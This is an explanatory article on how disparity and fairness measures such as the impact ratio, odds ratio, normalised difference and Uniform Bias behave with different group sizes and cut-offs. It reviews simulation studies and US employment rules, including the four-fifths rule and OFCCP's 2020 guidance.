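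Mutual information measures how much knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It is 0 if the outcome is independent of the group, and Charpentier mentions zero mutual information as another way to state the requirement of equal rates. Žliobaitė puts it on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by √(H(outcome) × H(group)), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. She doesn't recommend the measure, partly because it is never negative and so doesn't show which group is ahead, and partly because it is not linear and understates discrimination in the middle of the range.

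### Four rankings of the same three datasets

The harsher constructed series has rates of 20 and 80 percent. The next table shows all these measures at the two ends and the middle of that series.

| | P = 0.995 | P = 0.5 | P = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Impact ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Odds ratio | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Uniform Bias | 0.015 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
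| Normalised difference | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Phi | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Mutual information (0 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Elift | 3.94 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

The dataset with almost no protected people is the worst by Uniform Bias but almost perfectly fair by elift. Phi and mutual information are highest for the dataset with equal-sized groups, where the normalised difference is lowest.

This is because each table has two shortfalls. The protected group has too few favourable outcomes, and the unprotected group has too few unfavourable ones. The two shortfalls are the same number of people, but different fractions of what each group would have at parity.

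| | Protected people with favourable outcome | Expected at parity | Shortfall | Unprotected people with unfavourable outcome | Expected at parity | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 0.995 | 199 | 201.985 | 1.5% | 1 | 3.985 | 75% |
| P = 0.5 | 100 | 250 | 60% | 100 | 250 | 60% |
| P = 0.005 | 1 | 3.985 | 75% | 199 | 201.985 | 1.5% |

Uniform Bias is the first percentage. In general, the first is the mean difference times U/f and the second is the mean difference times P/(1 − f). The normalised difference divides the mean difference by the smaller of f/U and (1 − f)/P, so it equals the larger of the two percentages. Phi is their geometric mean, the square root of their product, so it is low whenever either percentage is low, as at both ends of the series.

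Elift, which uses neither, exceeds 1 by the mean difference times P/f. This equals the unprotected group's surplus of favourable outcomes divided by the number it would have at parity. When the unprotected group has five people, four have a favourable outcome, where about one would at parity. When it has 995, its rate is almost the same as the overall rate.

When nearly everybody is protected, the normalised difference avoids the low value that Uniform Bias gives, but it depends heavily on the few unprotected people. In the first dataset, four of the five unprotected people have the favourable outcome. If only three did, with nothing else changed, the normalised difference would fall from 0.75 to 0.50. If all five did, it would be 1, the worst possible value, although the outcomes of the 995 protected people would not have changed.

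The normalised difference also leads to a different conclusion about the milder series, where the rates are 40 and 50 percent. It divides the mean difference by the largest possible gap, which cannot exceed 1, so it is at least 0.10 throughout the series. It is 0.17 when there are 990 protected people, falls to 0.10 when they make up about 56 percent of the population, and rises to 0.20 when there are only 10. Half of the series meets Scarone and colleagues' 10 percent standard when measured by Uniform Bias, but almost all of it would fail when measured by the normalised difference.

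How closely measures agree also depends on the totals in the table. Brusco, Cradit and Steinley (2021), in *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, generated 100,000 random two-by-two tables for each of 15 combinations of how common the two attributes are. For each combination, they sorted 69 coefficients into two clusters by how strongly the coefficients correlated with each other. They then compared the clusters between combinations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 are no better than chance. The clusters when both attributes had a frequency of 10 percent closely matched those for frequencies of 10 and 30 percent (0.94), but not those for 30 and 50 percent (−0.02). So two measures that agree in one dataset may not agree in another with different group sizes.

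*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) derives a measure of bias from sample sizes and compares it with the difference and the ratio of two groups' error rates. The three measures can rank the same classifiers differently.

### Moving the cut-off

In the latent-score model, the normalised difference changes when an employer changes its cut-off, even though Žliobaitė designed it to allow for the share of people accepted. The following figures are for two groups of equal size with a score gap of d = 0.5.

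| Unprotected group passing | Protected group passing | Uniform Bias | Normalised difference | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.3% | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 30.9% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The normalised difference equals Uniform Bias in the last two rows, where fewer than half of all people pass and f is therefore below U. In the first row, where 84 percent of all people pass, it instead measures the unprotected group's shortfall of failures, since 10 percent of that group fail compared with 15.9 percent overall. The normalised difference is lowest, at 0.20, when half of all people pass, and rises as the overall pass rate moves away from half in either direction. Phi does the opposite, shrinking towards zero as the overall pass rate approaches 0 or 100 percent.

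Correcting for the largest possible gap removes only part of the effect of the cut-off. If the unprotected group's pass rate falls to 1 percent, the normalised difference reaches 0.62, even though the score gap is still 0.5.

The flat curve in the Adult experiment needs a different explanation. Suppose an employer picks a fixed fraction of people at random and sorts them with the unprotected group first, then mixes everyone else into the queue without regard to group. (Žliobaitė's simulations generate data in essentially this way.) At any cut-off, the sorted people contribute the largest possible gap and the rest contribute none, so the normalised difference always equals the fraction of people who were sorted.

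The latent-score model would not have given a flat curve for Adult. The logistic regression without sex had a normalised difference of 0.60 when it accepted 20 percent of people, which implies a score gap of about 0.74. With that gap, the normalised difference would fall to about 0.45 if the regression accepted 40 percent, and to 0.27 if it accepted two thirds. The scores in Adult apparently fit the partly sorted queue better than two normal distributions with equal spread.

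### Recovering the score gap

To measure the gap in scores regardless of the cut-off, an analyst can calculate d from the two pass rates. This gives 0.5 for every row of the last table, but it relies on the model's assumptions of a single cut-off and normal scores with equal spread.

Two pass rates are not enough to check these assumptions, because the formula gives an answer for any two rates between 0 and 1. If the spreads may differ, there are three unknowns: the gap, the ratio of the spreads and the position of the cut-off. Each further cut-off adds one unknown but two pass rates. Two cut-offs are therefore just enough to estimate the gap and the ratio of the spreads, and a third could be used to check the normal shape. The three risk levels in COMPAS give two cut-offs, but a table of people hired and rejected gives only one. An analyst who has the individual scores can measure the gap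 directly.

The rates also have to come from enough people, and neither can be 0 or 1. In the constructed dataset with five unprotected people, the calculated gap is 1.68 because four of them have the favourable outcome. The gap would be about 1.1 if three of them had it and infinite if all five did.

The normal shape matters because, with other distributions, other measures stay constant as the cut-off moves:

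| How the groups differ | Measure that stays constant |
|---|---|
| Uniform scores of equal width, one group shifted | Mean difference |
| Exponential scores with equal spread, one group shifted | Impact ratio |
| Logistic scores with equal spread, one group shifted | Odds ratio |
| Normal scores with equal spread, one group shifted | Score gap d |
| A fixed fraction of the queue sorted by group | Normalised difference |

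The first row holds only while some people in each group pass and some fail, and the second holds only while some people in each group fail. Uniform Bias also belongs in the second row if the group sizes don't change, since it then depends only on the impact ratio. A single pair of pass rates is compatible with every row, so you can't tell from it which measure would stay the same if the employer moved its cut-off.

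## Tests of the measures on data with known properties

Some researchers test disparity measures on artificial data because real datasets don't record how much discrimination went into them. The researchers choose the amount of discrimination, the group sizes and the share of favourable outcomes, then check how each measure's value changes.

### Sorting a fraction of the people

Žliobaitė's survey tests six measures on simulated data with a known amount of discrimination: the mean difference, the normalised difference, mutual information, the impact ratio, elift and the odds ratio. The data generator gives each of 10,000 simulated people a random score and a random group, so at first there is no discrimination. To add discrimination of 50 percent, it picks half of the people at random and reassigns group membership among them so that the highest scorers are in the unprotected group and the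 lowest scorers are in the protected group. The people with the highest scores overall then get the favourable outcome. The survey averages the results of 100 runs for each setting.

By this standard, an ideal measure would give 50 percent whatever the group sizes and the overall favourable rate. We can calculate exactly what each measure should give, as with the partly sorted queue described earlier. The table also includes Uniform Bias, which is newer than the survey.

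| Protected share | Overall favourable rate | Protected rate | Unprotected rate | Normalised difference | Uniform Bias | Mean difference | Impact ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 10.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 45% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 23.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 55% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 23.2 |
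| 90% | 90% | 89.4% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 2.2 |

The survey reports that the normalised difference recovers the chosen amount, while the mean difference and mutual information depend heavily on how balanced the data are. In the last row's setting, both stay near zero even when the generator sorts everybody, with a mean difference of 0.11 and mutual information of 0.03.

The impact ratio and the odds ratio also vary widely, while elift varies somewhat less. Žliobaitė's main example is a population in which 90 percent are protected and 10 percent get the favourable outcome. Sorting only 2.4 percent of these people pushes the impact ratio below 0.8. If 90 percent get the favourable outcome instead, the impact ratio is still 0.89 when everyone is sorted, so the four-fifths rule could never detect a problem.

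Žliobaitė therefore recommends the normalised difference in general, and the simpler mean difference when the groups and outcomes are roughly balanced. She advises against all ratios because they are hard to interpret and easily mislead. One reason is that they are asymmetric. If one group's rate is half the other's, the impact ratio is 0.5 or 2 depending on which group has the lower rate, and these values are not equally far from 1. Taking the logarithm of the ratio easily fixes this asymmetry.

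Averaging over 100 runs also hides how much the normalised difference can vary from one dataset to another. With 10,000 people and no discrimination, chance alone typically produces a gap of about one percentage point in the first and last rows of the table. The largest possible gap is 100 points in the first row but only 11 in the last, so the normalised difference is typically off from zero by 0.01 in the first row and 0.09 in the last. With 1,000 people, the typical error in the last row is 0.28.

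*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) simulates data with a 10 percent minority and points out that prediction errors may differ between the groups even when the same mechanism generates the data for both. The paper therefore shuffles the group labels 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce.

### Whether the generator decides the winner

The normalised difference wins this test because the generator uses the same definition of discrimination. Scarone and colleagues replaced the random sorting with an exact formula. If s is the fraction of people sorted, the number of favourable outcomes in the protected group is

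actual number = parity number − s × (parity number − fewest possible)

Here the parity number is what the group would have at the overall rate, and the fewest possible is what it would have if the unprotected group came first. Solving for s gives

s = (parity number − actual number) / (parity number − fewest possible)

This is the normalised difference, the shortfall divided by the largest possible shortfall. The algebra therefore guarantees that the simulation recovers s.

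The match holds only when the protected group is behind. When the group is ahead, Scarone and colleagues' formula divides by a separate maximum, as D′ does in genetics.

For a different kind of discrimination, the impact ratio would be robust, while the normalised difference would be misleading. Suppose an employer assesses everyone by the same standard, then discards half of the successful applications from the protected group without filling the vacancies. The protected group's acceptance rate is then half the unprotected group's, so the impact ratio is always 0.5, which is exactly the fraction of the protected group's successful applications that the employer kept, regardless of group sizes. But if 90 percent of applicants are protected, the normalised difference is 0.80 when the employer accepts 90 percent of the unprotected group and 0.09 when it accepts 10 percent.

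Uniform Bias also has its own data generator, the swapping procedure from which Scarone and colleagues derive the measure. In data generated this way, Uniform Bias recovers the chosen amount of bias exactly.

Žliobaitė's simulation clearly shows how much the other measures depend on group sizes and favourable rates when discrimination works by sorting. It can't show that real discrimination works this way, and it doesn't show that the other measures lose information. For a fixed protected share and overall rate, the mean difference, the impact ratio and the odds ratio all change steadily as s increases. An analyst who knew that share and rate and trusted the generator could work out from the impact ratio of 0.94 in the last row that half of the people had been sorted.

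Later generators can introduce bias in more than one way. *Bias on Demand* (Baumann et al., 2023) presents an open-source tool that builds different types of bias into synthetic data. *FairSelect* (2026) simulates several sources of bias in clinical prediction, including severe imbalance between groups and rare positive outcomes within a group. It uses these simulations to test methods for reducing unfairness but doesn't compare the disparity measures.

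### Estimating the bias of a real dataset

Sharif Rohani and Baeza-Yates (2023), in *Measuring Bias*, used Žliobaitė's generator to estimate how much bias a real dataset contains. As Scarone and colleagues describe it, the method first creates a synthetic dataset with the same group sizes and number of favourable outcomes as the real one, but no disparity. It then adds the same amount of bias to both datasets, calculates a measure such as the impact ratio for each, and repeats this with several amounts of bias. A linear regression on the pairs of values gives the estimate.

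The Adult income data show why this works and why it is more complicated than necessary. There are 1,179 high-earning women in the real data and 2,594 in the aligned data. Suppose the method sorts a random fifth of the records in each dataset. That fifth contains more men than high incomes, so sorting assigns all its high incomes to men. Only the high-earning women in the other four fifths keep theirs, about 943 in the real data and 2,075 in the aligned data. The first number is still 45 percent of the second, as it would be for any other fraction. If we plotted the pairs of counts for different fractions, they would lie on a line with a slope of 0.45, and the estimated bias would be 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The same figure follows directly from the original counts. With the impact ratio instead of counts, the pairs lie on a curve, so a straight line fits them only approximately.

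Scarone and colleagues reached the same conclusion through their formula, which makes both the simulation and the regression unnecessary. They reproduced the earlier experiments and found that the random results fluctuated closely around their exact curves. This agreement confirms that the formula describes the generator correctly, but doesn't show whether the generator describes discrimination. They say the comparison also exposed inconsistencies in the earlier experiments, but don't list them.

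We can calculate both the generator's s and Uniform Bias from the counts the paper gives for nine public datasets. Negative values again mean more "positive" labels than at parity, which is not always an advantage.

| Dataset | Generator's s | Uniform Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Bank | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Default | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Fertility | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Diabetes | −0.11 | −0.07 |
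| Autism | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| COMPAS | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Kidney | −0.33 | −0.10 |
| Abalone | −0.35 | −0.36 |

The two columns are identical in the first four rows because each of these datasets has fewer positive labels than unprotected people. They can differ when the protected group has more positive labels than parity would give it. In Kidney, the group has 212 positive labels, compared with 193 at parity and a possible maximum of 250. The surplus of 19 is a third of the largest possible surplus but only a tenth of the parity number. None of the nine datasets has a shortfall on which the two measures disagree, so the datasets can't help to choose between the measures for that purpose.

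### All possible confusion matrices

Brzezinski and colleagues examined every result that a classifier could produce, so they did not have to choose a mechanism. A confusion matrix counts a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions for each true class. With two classes and two groups, it has eight cells. The researchers generated all 553,270,671 ways to distribute 56 people among these cells.

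They then calculated six fairness measures for each matrix. They followed Žliobaitė's advice to avoid ratios, so each measure is the difference between the two groups' values of some rate. They compared the distribution of values at five shares of people in the protected group and five shares of people in the positive class, both ranging from 1/28 to 27/28.

| Measure | Rate compared between the groups | Distribution unchanged when group share changes | Distribution unchanged when class share changes | Chance of exactly zero stays nearly constant |
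|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy equality | Correct predictions among everyone | No | No | Yes |
| Statistical parity | Positive predictions among everyone | No | No | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | Positive predictions among actual positives | Yes | No | No |
| Predictive equality | Positive predictions among actual negatives | Yes | No | No |
| Positive predictive parity | Actual positives among positive predictions | No | No | No |
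| Negative predictive parity | Actual negatives among negative predictions | No | No | No |

Every measure's distribution changes when the class share changes. The distributions of equal opportunity and predictive equality stay the same when the group share changes, except that these measures are more often undefined at the extremes. The distributions of accuracy equality and statistical parity (the mean difference with its sign reversed) change less drastically than the others. Both measures always have many possible values and are undefined only if one group is empty.

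Having few positives makes a classifier more likely to look perfectly fair under equal opportunity. If only two of the 56 people are actual positives, one in each group, the classifier either finds or misses the single positive in each group. The measure can then only be −1, 0 or 1, and it is exactly 0 in half of the matrices. If both positives are in the same group, the measure is undefined. Predictive equality has the same problem when there are few negatives.

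Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that accuracy equality and statistical parity are the most reliable of the six measures for imbalanced data. Žliobaitė found that the mean difference, which is the same measure as statistical parity, is unreliable for such data. The two studies fix different quantities. Žliobaitė fixes the share of favourable outcomes, which limits how large the mean difference can be. Brzezinski and colleagues fix the share of people who truly belong to the positive class and let the classifier accept any number of people, from none to all. Their results average over all acceptance rates, which largely hides the limit that Žliobaitė found. Brzezinski and colleagues also test only whether the distribution of each measure's values stays similar, since their data contain no known amount of discrimination to recover.

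Treating every matrix as equally likely also affects the results. In a group of 28 people with 14 actual positives, the classifier may accept 0 to 14 of the positives and 0 to 14 of the negatives, which makes 225 possible results. It accepts 14 people in 15 of these results, but accepts nobody in only one. If all 28 people are positives, there are 29 possible results, one for each number accepted. Acceptance rates near one half are therefore much more common in the first case. This alone changes the distribution of statistical parity, even though that measure ignores the true classes.

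Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, and that people are unlikely to use a classifier that is nearly always wrong. They argue that the alternatives require more assumptions, and point out that classifiers can make many errors for a while after conditions suddenly change. They also warn that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often the measures are undefined or exactly zero.

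### Six classifiers on the Adult data

As a practical check, the same researchers trained six types of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from Adult. They varied either the share of women or the share of high earners from 1 to 99 percent and kept the other at 50 percent. Women and men had the same share of high earners in every sample. (The paper gives 55 poor women, 55 rich women, 495 poor men and 495 rich men as an example of a sample with 10 percent high earners, but these numbers describe a sample with 10 percent women.) For each setting, they made 50 random splits and held back about a third of the people for testing.

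Changing the share of women made little difference. When the share of high earners changed, accuracy equality and statistical parity were the most stable measures, and the two predictive parities were the least stable. Equal opportunity became erratic when high earners were rare. These results fit those from the enumeration, but the extreme samples are very small. A sample with 1 percent high earners has 11 of them, with about four in the test set. Equal opportunity then compares roughly two women with two men, so a single prediction can change it by 50 percentage points.

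The stability of statistical parity also offers limited reassurance, because a classifier that labels almost nobody a high earner will do so at nearly equal rates for women and men. Its statistical parity will be close to zero however it treats the few actual high earners. With 1 percent high earners in the data, the random forest identified only 3 percent of them on average and the logistic regression 4 percent. The nearest-neighbour classifier did no better than chance in any of the 50 splits.

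The experiment also changes the classifiers along with the test data, so it can't separate effects on the classifier from effects on the measure. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) studies how scarce outcomes and small groups in the training data can lead to unequal true positive rates, the rates that equal opportunity compares. It evaluates fairness on the true population, whatever data the classifier was trained on. A test of the measures could instead keep the classifier fixed and change only the proportions in the test data.

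### When differences and ratios agree

None of these tests compares a difference with a ratio of the same two rates in trained models. Yeh and colleagues do this for false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. Their main theoretical result says how far the ratio can vary once the difference is known. If both rates lie between L and H and differ by D, then

D/H ≤ 1 − ratio ≤ D/(L + D)

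where the ratio is the smaller rate divided by the larger. If both rates are between 0.3 and 0.7, a difference of 0.1 means a ratio between 0.75 and 0.86. If they are between 0.01 and 0.41, the same difference allows any ratio from 0.09 to 0.76. The two measures therefore agree best when the rates stay within a narrow range well above zero.

In that case, Yeh and colleagues suggest estimating 1 − ratio as the midpoint of the two limits. They state that the error is at most (1 − L/H)/2, which is 0.29 for rates between 0.3 and 0.7. This bound is much too large because of a mistake in the algebra. The largest possible error is (1 − √(L/H))²/2, or 0.06, so the estimate is more useful than they suggest.

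They illustrated the theory with two datasets, comparing African American and white defendants in COMPAS, and Democrats and Republicans in LIAR, a set of political statements labelled as true or false. For each dataset, they drew 1.5 million logistic regression models with random parameters. The models' accuracies were all between about 0.3 and 0.7, so the difference and the ratio were nearly interchangeable. The two measures often disagreed for error rates, which ranged from 0 to 1.

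Removing group membership and closely related features from the inputs kept the differences in error rates small, but their ratios could still take almost any value. A model may therefore satisfy a rule that requires a small difference even if no one has tried to make the model fair.

Nobody would use most of the models with random parameters, so they raise the same doubt as equally likely matrices. Yeh and colleagues therefore also trained models in two ways. The first added a penalty for either the difference or the ratio to the usual training objective, and both versions produced nearly the same combinations of difference and ratio. The second used a Seldonian algorithm, which is designed to guarantee with high confidence that a model meets a stated limit. On COMPAS, ratios varied widely among models with a limit on the difference in false negative rates, but not among models with a limit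 on the ratio.

This is the main experimental support for their advice to prefer ratios, but they used the same limits, from 0.025 to 0.2, for both measures. Because 1 − ratio is never smaller than the difference, a given limit is always at least as strict for the ratio. A researcher could get similar ratios from the difference method by setting a lower limit when the rates are low.

When rates are low, a small difference between them produces a ratio far from 1. Žliobaitė treats this as exaggeration, while Yeh and colleagues treat it as a warning of a disparity that the difference misses, so they give opposite advice. Whether the ratio gives this warning also depends on which rates are compared. In Yeh and colleagues' example, the rates of wrongly flagged defendants are 1 and 2 percent, a ratio of 0.5, but the rates of correctly cleared people are 99 and 98 percent, a ratio of 0.99.

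## How US employment rules handle conflicting measures

A researcher can report a ratio and a difference side by side, but an agency that enforces hiring law has to decide which gaps to pursue. US agencies have mostly relied on the impact ratio and added exceptions for cases where it gives strange results.

### The four-fifths rule

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment, but it was unclear whether the ban covered hiring tests that unintentionally disadvantaged Black applicants. Raghavan and Kim write that several federal agencies issued different guidelines on such tests. In 1978, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Justice and Labor agreed on a common version, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

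These guidelines contain the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the rate for the most selected group, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer must then validate the test, which means showing by accepted professional methods that it suits the job. A test without adverse impact doesn't have to be validated. Since validation is complicated and expensive, employers have a strong reason to keep the ratio of selection rates above 0.8.

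The agencies meant the rule as a practical guide to which employers to investigate, and ruled out using it to resolve individual complaints. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it comes from a small sample, or if the employer's special efforts to recruit from the disadvantaged group changed who applied.

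The four-fifths rule has even less force in court. In a case under Title VII, the part of the 1964 act that covers employment, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business equally well. Disparity measures matter mainly in the first step, and courts don't use a fixed ratio to decide it. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court described the four-fifths rule as no more than "a rule of thumb for the courts", and federal appeals courts have taken the same view. A ratio below 0.8 sometimes gets a case past this step, but often doesn't when the sample is small, and a ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear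 the employer.

### Why courts also test for significance

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex, and the other has 10 of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would still have been 0.67, but men would have been hired at the lower rate.

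Courts therefore also ask how easily the gap could have arisen by chance. They commonly use Fisher's exact test or the chi-squared test, with a significance threshold of 10, 5 or 1 percent. Raghavan and Kim call the disparity clearly more meaningful at the larger firm, but even there z is only 1.6, a probability of about 10 percent. At these hiring rates, z doesn't reach 2 until there are 150 applicants of each sex.

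Statisticians began to criticise the four-fifths rule soon after the agencies adopted it. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* cites a 1979 analysis by Greenberg showing that applying the rule mechanically is likely to produce false alarms more than 5 percent of the time, without greatly reducing the number of real disparities it misses.

Significance tests can't replace the ratio, however, because their results depend on the number of applicants and on the selection rate. Raghavan and Kim point out that a gap between 0.1 and 5.1 percent takes less data to detect than one between 50 and 55 percent. The formula for z gives about 80 people per group for the first gap and about 800 for the second, although both gaps are five percentage points.

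Even together, the two tests don't establish that the true ratio is below 0.8. A significant result is evidence only that the two rates differ, meaning that the true ratio is not 1. With 150 applicants of each sex, the observed ratio of 0.67 is significantly different from 1, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.94. An employer could accept that women are at a disadvantage and still argue that the true ratio may satisfy the four-fifths rule. The housing paper therefore recommends testing the ratio itself against the chosen threshold.

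### The 2020 rule for federal contractors

OFCCP, the agency that monitored hiring by federal contractors, tried to specify more precisely how it would combine these tests. Its November 2020 rule listed the evidence it needed before it could send a contractor a formal notice of discrimination. In disparate-impact cases, according to an analysis published by JD Supra, it had to present quantitative evidence, show that the disparity was practically significant, and identify the policy or practice that caused it. It didn't have to identify a single practice if the parts of the selection process couldn't be separated.

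The thresholds for statistical significance were those given earlier, a z of 2 or a probability of 0.05. The housing paper calls this probability one-sided, but a one-sided probability of 0.05 corresponds to a z of only 1.64. The two thresholds nearly match if the probability covers gaps in both directions.

Practical significance was harder to define. OFCCP explained it as "meaningful harm to the disfavored group", as quoted in Constangy's *OFCCP codifies procedures to resolve discrimination claims*, but declined to adopt a formal definition. The agency said that no single measure suited every employment decision, but that it would typically use the impact ratio. It also published a scale for the ratio, and Kaylin's *OFCCP Issues Final Regulations on PDNs and NOVs* reproduces it in full. The housing paper describes a second scale, for the difference in selection rates.

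| Practical significance | Impact ratio | Difference in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely or very unlikely | Above 0.8 | 2 percentage points or less |
| Likely | 0.7 to 0.8 | 2 to 5 points |
| Very likely | Below 0.7 | More than 5 points |

An impact ratio above 0.9 made practical significance "very unlikely" rather than just "unlikely". According to Scarone and colleagues, the statistician Joseph Gastwirth (2022) observes in *A summary of the statistical aspects of the procedures* that OFCCP built its classification around the impact ratio but allowed itself to use other measures, such as the odds ratio, and to decide each case on its facts. The rule therefore didn't determine what should happen when two permitted measures disagreed.

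### The exception for low selection rates

The scale for differences was for employers that select only a small fraction of applicants. Raghavan and Kim give the example of an employer that hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75, so practical significance is "likely" on the ratio scale. But the difference is only half a percentage point, so practical significance is unlikely or very unlikely on the difference scale. OFCCP considered the difference because, at low selection rates, the ratio can fall below 0.8 even when very few applicants are affected.

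This exception matters only when the higher selection rate is below 10 percent. The ratio's distance from 1 is the mean difference divided by the higher rate, so a ratio below 0.8 means a difference of more than a fifth of that rate. If the higher rate is 10 percent or more, that difference exceeds two points, which is too large for the exception. For example, an employer that selects 30 percent of the unprotected group could never benefit from it, because a ratio below 0.8 would mean a difference of more than six points.

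"Very few applicants" here means a small fraction of them, not necessarily a small number. In the example with rates of 2 and 1.5 percent, z reaches 2 only when each group has about 5,500 people, and by then the employer has hired about 28 fewer Black applicants than it would have at the white applicants' rate. With 100,000 Black applicants, it would have hired 500 fewer, though the rates would still differ by only half a percentage point. Since OFCCP also required statistical significance, the cases that needed the exception would mostly have involved large employers, where half a point can be a lot of people. The shortfall, another measure that OFCCP had used, would have shown this.

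The exception also corrects the ratio only when selection rates are low. Raghavan and Kim contrast their first employer with one that hires 90 percent of white applicants and 73 percent of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.81, so practical significance is "unlikely", although the difference is 17 points. With 100 applicants in each group, z is 3.1. On the scale for differences, this gap would be "very likely" to be practically significant, but that scale was for low selection rates. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the more selective employer, which affects far fewer Black applicants, is the greater threat to equal opportunity. They add that judging either case properly would require more information about the job and the selection procedure.

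### Six cases with conflicting verdicts

The 2016 chapter by Oswald, Dunleavy and Shaw, the source of two rows shown earlier, compares the measures at overall selection rates of 50 and 10 percent. The protected group is a tenth of the applicants in every row. The last column adds the total number of applicants at which z would reach 2.

| Overall rate | Protected rate | Unprotected rate | Mean difference | Impact ratio | Odds ratio | Uniform Bias | Applicants needed |
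|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.2% | 50.2% | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 27,800 |
| 10% | 8.2% | 10.2% | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 4,400 |
| 10% | 5.5% | 10.5% | 0.05 | 0.52 | 2.02 | 0.45 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 41% | 51% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.18 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 1% | 11% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 12.2 | 0.90 | 400 |

Scarone and colleagues reproduce these cases with several misprints, corrected here. Their text gives a mean difference of .2 where the table has .02. In the fourth row, they print an overall rate of .5 instead of .1, an unprotected rate of 105 instead of .105, and an impact ratio of .542 instead of .524. They divide the odds the other way round, so their odds ratios are below 1.

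When the mean difference is fixed, every other measure shows a larger disparity at the lower overall rate. A ten-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.80 when half of the applicants succeed and 0.09 when a tenth do. The sizes in the last column also differ a lot, but the figure of 400 is only rough because the protected group would have 40 members and an expected 0.4 hires, too few for the normal approximation.

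The second and fifth rows both have an impact ratio of 0.804, just above the four-fifths threshold. According to Scarone and colleagues, the odds ratio indicates adverse impact in the fifth row but not in the second. They don't state their threshold, but any value between 1.27 and 1.50 would give these results. A threshold of 0.8 for their inverted odds ratio would also indicate adverse impact in the second row, where the value is 0.786.

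The reason for the split is that the odds ratio combines success and failure:

odds ratio = (f_u / f_p) × (1 − f_p) / (1 − f_u)

The first factor, the inverse of the impact ratio, is 1.24 in both rows. The second factor is the failure ratio. In the second row, about nine tenths of each group fail, so the failure ratio is 1.02 and hardly changes the result. In the fifth row, 59 percent of the protected group and 49 percent of the unprotected group fail, so it is 1.20. When selection rates are low, the odds ratio therefore gives almost the same information as the impact ratio, and using it instead would not solve the problem that OFCCP's exception addresses.

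Uniform Bias is 0.18 in both rows, above the 10 percent standard. Scarone and colleagues count this as further support for the odds ratio result in the fifth row. But for a protected group of this size, the standard is just equivalent to an impact ratio threshold of 0.89.

Whether Uniform Bias supports the odds ratio also depends on the group sizes. If the protected group made up nine tenths of the applicants in the fifth row, with the same two selection rates, the odds ratio would still be 1.50, but Uniform Bias would be only 0.02 and would agree with the four-fifths rule. Uniform Bias does describe the gap clearly. In both rows, the protected group has 18 percent fewer selections than it would at the overall rate.

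OFCCP's two scales would also have conflicted in this table. In the fifth row, the ratio of 0.80 makes practical significance "unlikely", while the ten-point difference makes it "very likely". In the second row, both scales make it unlikely, but only just. If the same two-point difference were between rates of 4 and 6 percent, the ratio would be 0.67, which makes practical significance "very likely". The exception covers this kind of case.

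### From rule of thumb to software metric

Many developers encounter the four-fifths rule as a threshold in a software package, without its legal context. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace this separation from the law to a 2015 definition by Feldman and colleagues, under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if its impact ratio is 0.8 or less. This definition treats a low ratio as disparate impact itself, for any decision with a good and a bad outcome, whereas the guidelines treated it as evidence for certain agencies to consider in employment cases.

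The definition also compares a group with the majority, whereas the guidelines compare it with the group that has the highest selection rate. If an employer selects 50 percent of the majority, 60 percent of one minority and 45 percent of another, the second minority's ratio is 0.90 relative to the majority but 0.75 relative to the first minority. The second minority's selection rate therefore meets the definition's standard but violates the guidelines' rule.

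Watkins and colleagues looked at seven fairness products in early 2022 and found that six came with a suggested threshold of 80 percent. Aequitas, an open-source toolkit, also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, such as the ratio of false positive rates. The documentation for another product, Audit-AI, described the four-fifths ratio as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Fairlearn, the seventh, had no suggested threshold, but the researchers found a data scientist who noticed this and used the 80 percent figure from AIF360 instead.

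The paper's legal argument is sound, but it wrongly states that swapping the favourable and unfavourable outcomes turns the impact ratio into its reciprocal, which is true only of the odds ratio.

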